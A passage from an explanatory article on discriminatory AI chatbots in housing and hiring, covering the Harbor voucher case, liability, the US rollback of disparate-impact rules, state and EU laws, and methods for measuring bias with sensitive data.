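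An instruction meant as a safeguard can also discriminate. Jinbo Chen, who founded a company that builds leasing software, imagines two people writing to a leasing chatbot on a Saturday. The first asks about the view from the balcony and gets photographs, a price and an application link. The second asks whether the same flat is wheelchair accessible. The chatbot has been instructed not to answer such questions, so it replies that someone will call on Monday. By then the flat is taken. The operator presumably had a reasonable aim, to avoid giving wrong information about access, but only disabled people and their families face the delay. Chen recommends giving everyone the same application link and viewing times in the same conversation, even if staff have to answer some questions later. Chen has a commercial interest in the subject, but the fix costs very little and would work with any vendor's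 chatbot.

Adding "do not discriminate" to the system prompt would not have helped Richardson. A chatbot told to reject vouchers and to treat everyone equally could follow both instructions by rejecting every voucher.

### Who is responsible

A landlord remains responsible for its rental policy even when it is communicated through software. American courts have also applied the Fair Housing Act to many kinds of firms that serve landlords, so suing PERQ alongside Harbor was legally plausible. A vendor's position is weakest if it offered clients the unlawful option, as Tenant Turner allegedly did, and stronger if a client typed the rule into a free-text box and the vendor never saw it.

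A settlement binds only the parties who sign it, so Chen overstates the effect of a 2024 settlement of $2.275 million by SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, in arguing that it "established that both vendor and operator face liability". In the Harbor case, the parties expressly admitted nothing. These agreements show that vendors will pay and change their products to avoid a trial, but not what a court would have decided.

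The firm that trained the underlying model is less directly involved. If a landlord types "we do not accept Section 8" into the system prompt of a chatbot built on GPT or Claude, nothing in the model's training caused the refusal. The firm's position would be different if the model had invented the policy or discouraged Black renters without being instructed to.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

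American lawyers call indirect discrimination "disparate impact". On 23 April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". HUD then said it would prioritise intentional discrimination and withdrew its guidance on disparate impact (National Consumer Law Center [NCLC], 2026). In January 2026 it proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act (HUD, 2026). By August it had also proposed removing similar rules for organisations that receive its money.

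Other parts of the government have gone further. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the health department did so in a final rule described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. Two organisations sued over those changes on 29 October 2026, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

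HUD gives two main reasons in its proposal. The first comes from the executive order, which says that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that disparate-impact liability treats any difference in outcomes as discrimination. That description doesn't fit HUD's own test, under which a rule with an unequal effect is lawful if the landlord can justify it. Landlords could still reasonably worry about lawsuits, since most rules affect groups unequally.

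HUD's second reason is that courts should interpret the Act. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so HUD's rules no longer carry special weight, and HUD thinks they serve little purpose. In its comments on the proposal, NFHA (2026) replies that HUD is not simply deferring to the courts, because it had already announced that it would not enforce the Act in any disparate-impact case. This seems right, since HUD could leave interpretation to judges and still bring cases under the interpretation they have adopted.

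HUD cannot abolish disparate-impact liability, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and an agency can't overrule the Court. In *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, a law firm's client alert, Kelly (2026) therefore advises landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects even if HUD removes its regulations.

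The Harbor case also depended little on federal enforcement, since a private group investigated and sued. According to Chen, private non-profits processed 74% of housing discrimination complaints in 2024, and HUD processed less than 5%. But many of these groups rely on federal grants. NFHA's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge blocked HUD's changes to the grant programme, which would have defunded more than 100 of them. If these groups closed, testers would be less likely to find another chatbot like Harbor's, whatever claims the law allowed.

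### State rules: Colorado, California and others

States have taken up some of the work. In September 2026 fourteen attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment, which NFHA (2026) welcomed. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier $2.5 million settlement between Massachusetts and a student-loan company whose models used the average default rate of an applicant's college. A college can be a proxy for race, as a voucher can, and the attorney general alleged that the company had failed to guard against an unequal effect on Black and Hispanic applicants.

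HUD has also put pressure on the states. Its September 2025 guidance threatened the federal recognition and funding of state agencies that enforce protections beyond those in the federal Act, according to the complaint summarised in National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026). A ban on refusing vouchers is one such protection. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued in March 2026, but Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes* reports that a group of states has agreed to drop what appears to be the same case.

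Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI discrimination in 2024. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), explains that the Act covers AI systems that make, or substantially help to make, "consequential decisions" about matters such as housing, jobs, loans and health care. It applies to both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact. As first passed, the Act required operators to use reasonable care and run a risk-management programme. The legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for amendments, so operators should work from the current text, not the 2024 version.

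**California** has several narrower sets of rules. Landlords there may not refuse tenants because they pay with vouchers, so Harbor's alleged policy would be unlawful whether a person or a program announced it. Since October 2025, state employment regulations have confirmed that discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools, and they make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations require larger businesses that replace human judgement with automated technology in important decisions, including housing, to notify people, explain the process and usually let them opt out. A renter would be told that software was making the decision, but the privacy regulations don't forbid an unequal result. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) has also formally opposed HUD's plan to drop its disparate-impact rules.

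New Jersey's detailed disparate-impact rules apply to income thresholds in housing and to automated tools, according to JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. Texas's AI law, by contrast, requires proof of intent, and a disparate impact is not sufficient evidence of it, according to National Law Review. The same "no vouchers" reply from a chatbot could therefore be unlawful in New Jersey but carry no liability under the Texas AI law.

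### Which chatbots are high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies a chatbot as high-risk if its provider, the business that develops it or sells it under its own name, intends it for one of the uses listed in an annex. These include selecting job applicants, admitting or grading students, deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life or health insurance. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk. One that only collects their documents may be exempt, because the Act excludes narrow procedural tasks unless the system profiles people. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for hiring.

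For high-risk systems that learn from data, the provider has to

- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will serve,
- examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them, and
- limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, so that biased outputs do not become the next round of training data.

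The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and make sure any data it feeds in is suitable.

These duties address some of the faults in earlier chatbots, such as a recruitment assistant that underrates applicants who write in a dialect, but they would have done almost nothing about Harbor's chatbot. Private letting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although a letting chatbot would count as high-risk if it assessed applicants' creditworthiness. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules people have written, so a wholly preprogrammed chatbot may not count as AI. And representative data can't correct a policy the landlord imposed.

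An older law, the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, fits the case better. It covers housing offered to the public and forbids indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin unless the landlord can justify it. It applies equally to a chatbot, a letting agent and a sign in the window. EU law gives less protection against housing discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, and most of the rules on these are national.

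The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes to digital law, and they will now reportedly apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. Until then, a job applicant who suspects a recruitment chatbot of discrimination has to rely on equality and data protection law, which give her rights against the employer but do not require the developer to examine the chatbot's data first.

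### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

Someone has to know who belongs to each group to discover that a rule rejects 20% of one and 1.25% of another. European data protection law restricts the use of information such as race, religion, health and sexual orientation. A company that never collects this information protects its users' privacy but can't calculate each group's rejection rate.

The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access, prevent reuse, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the businesses that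 use them. Without such an extension, the operator of an ordinary letting chatbot would need another legal basis, such as the renter's explicit consent.

Supporters of collecting sensitive data argue that not having it mainly protects the operator. Without the data, a landlord can sincerely deny knowing of any unequal effect, and a renter who received one refusal cannot prove it. Deleting the sensitive data also leaves proxies for it in place, and nobody can then measure their effect.

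The argument against collecting demographic data to detect discrimination is that the data can also enable it. A landlord who asks enquirers for their religion can reject them for it, and a stolen file of tenants' religions or sexual orientations could put people in danger. Companies do not always keep their promises about how they will use data, as people discovered when their private messages were used to build the chatbot Lee Luda. The groups with the most reason to fear discrimination also have the most reason not to answer, which can make the results misleading.

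An operator often doesn't need to ask everyone. In the example above, a voluntary survey of one enquirer in ten would cover about 200 Black enquirers and 800 others. The rule would have turned away 40 of the Black enquirers and 10 of the others, a gap that is obvious without the other 9,000 people's details. The operator would need more data to detect smaller gaps or gaps affecting smaller groups.

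Another method is to guess race from names and addresses, without asking enquirers. Suppose the guess correctly labels 1,600 of the 2,000 Black enquirers and wrongly labels 400 of the others as Black. If the errors are unrelated to who has a voucher, the rule turns away 16.3% of those labelled Black and 2.2% of the rest. The measured gap is then 14.1 points instead of 18.8, so guessing tends to understate discrimination. It also assigns people a race without their knowledge, which many would dislike more than being asked.

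It is safer if the people who hold the data are not the ones who make decisions. An outside body could keep the survey answers, match them with the chatbot's refusals and give the landlord only the totals, as long as the groups are large enough that no one can be identified. OpenAI did something similar when it had a model compare private chats and pass only summaries to its researchers. Testers with invented identities need no customer data, but they learn only how a chatbot treats one profile, not how many real people match it.

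How much sensitive data an operator needs depends on where the discrimination comes from. A bias a model has learned may show only when someone compares how it treats different users. But Harbor could have checked its alleged rule by reading the chatbot's settings and looking up who holds vouchers in Illinois, without asking renters about their race.
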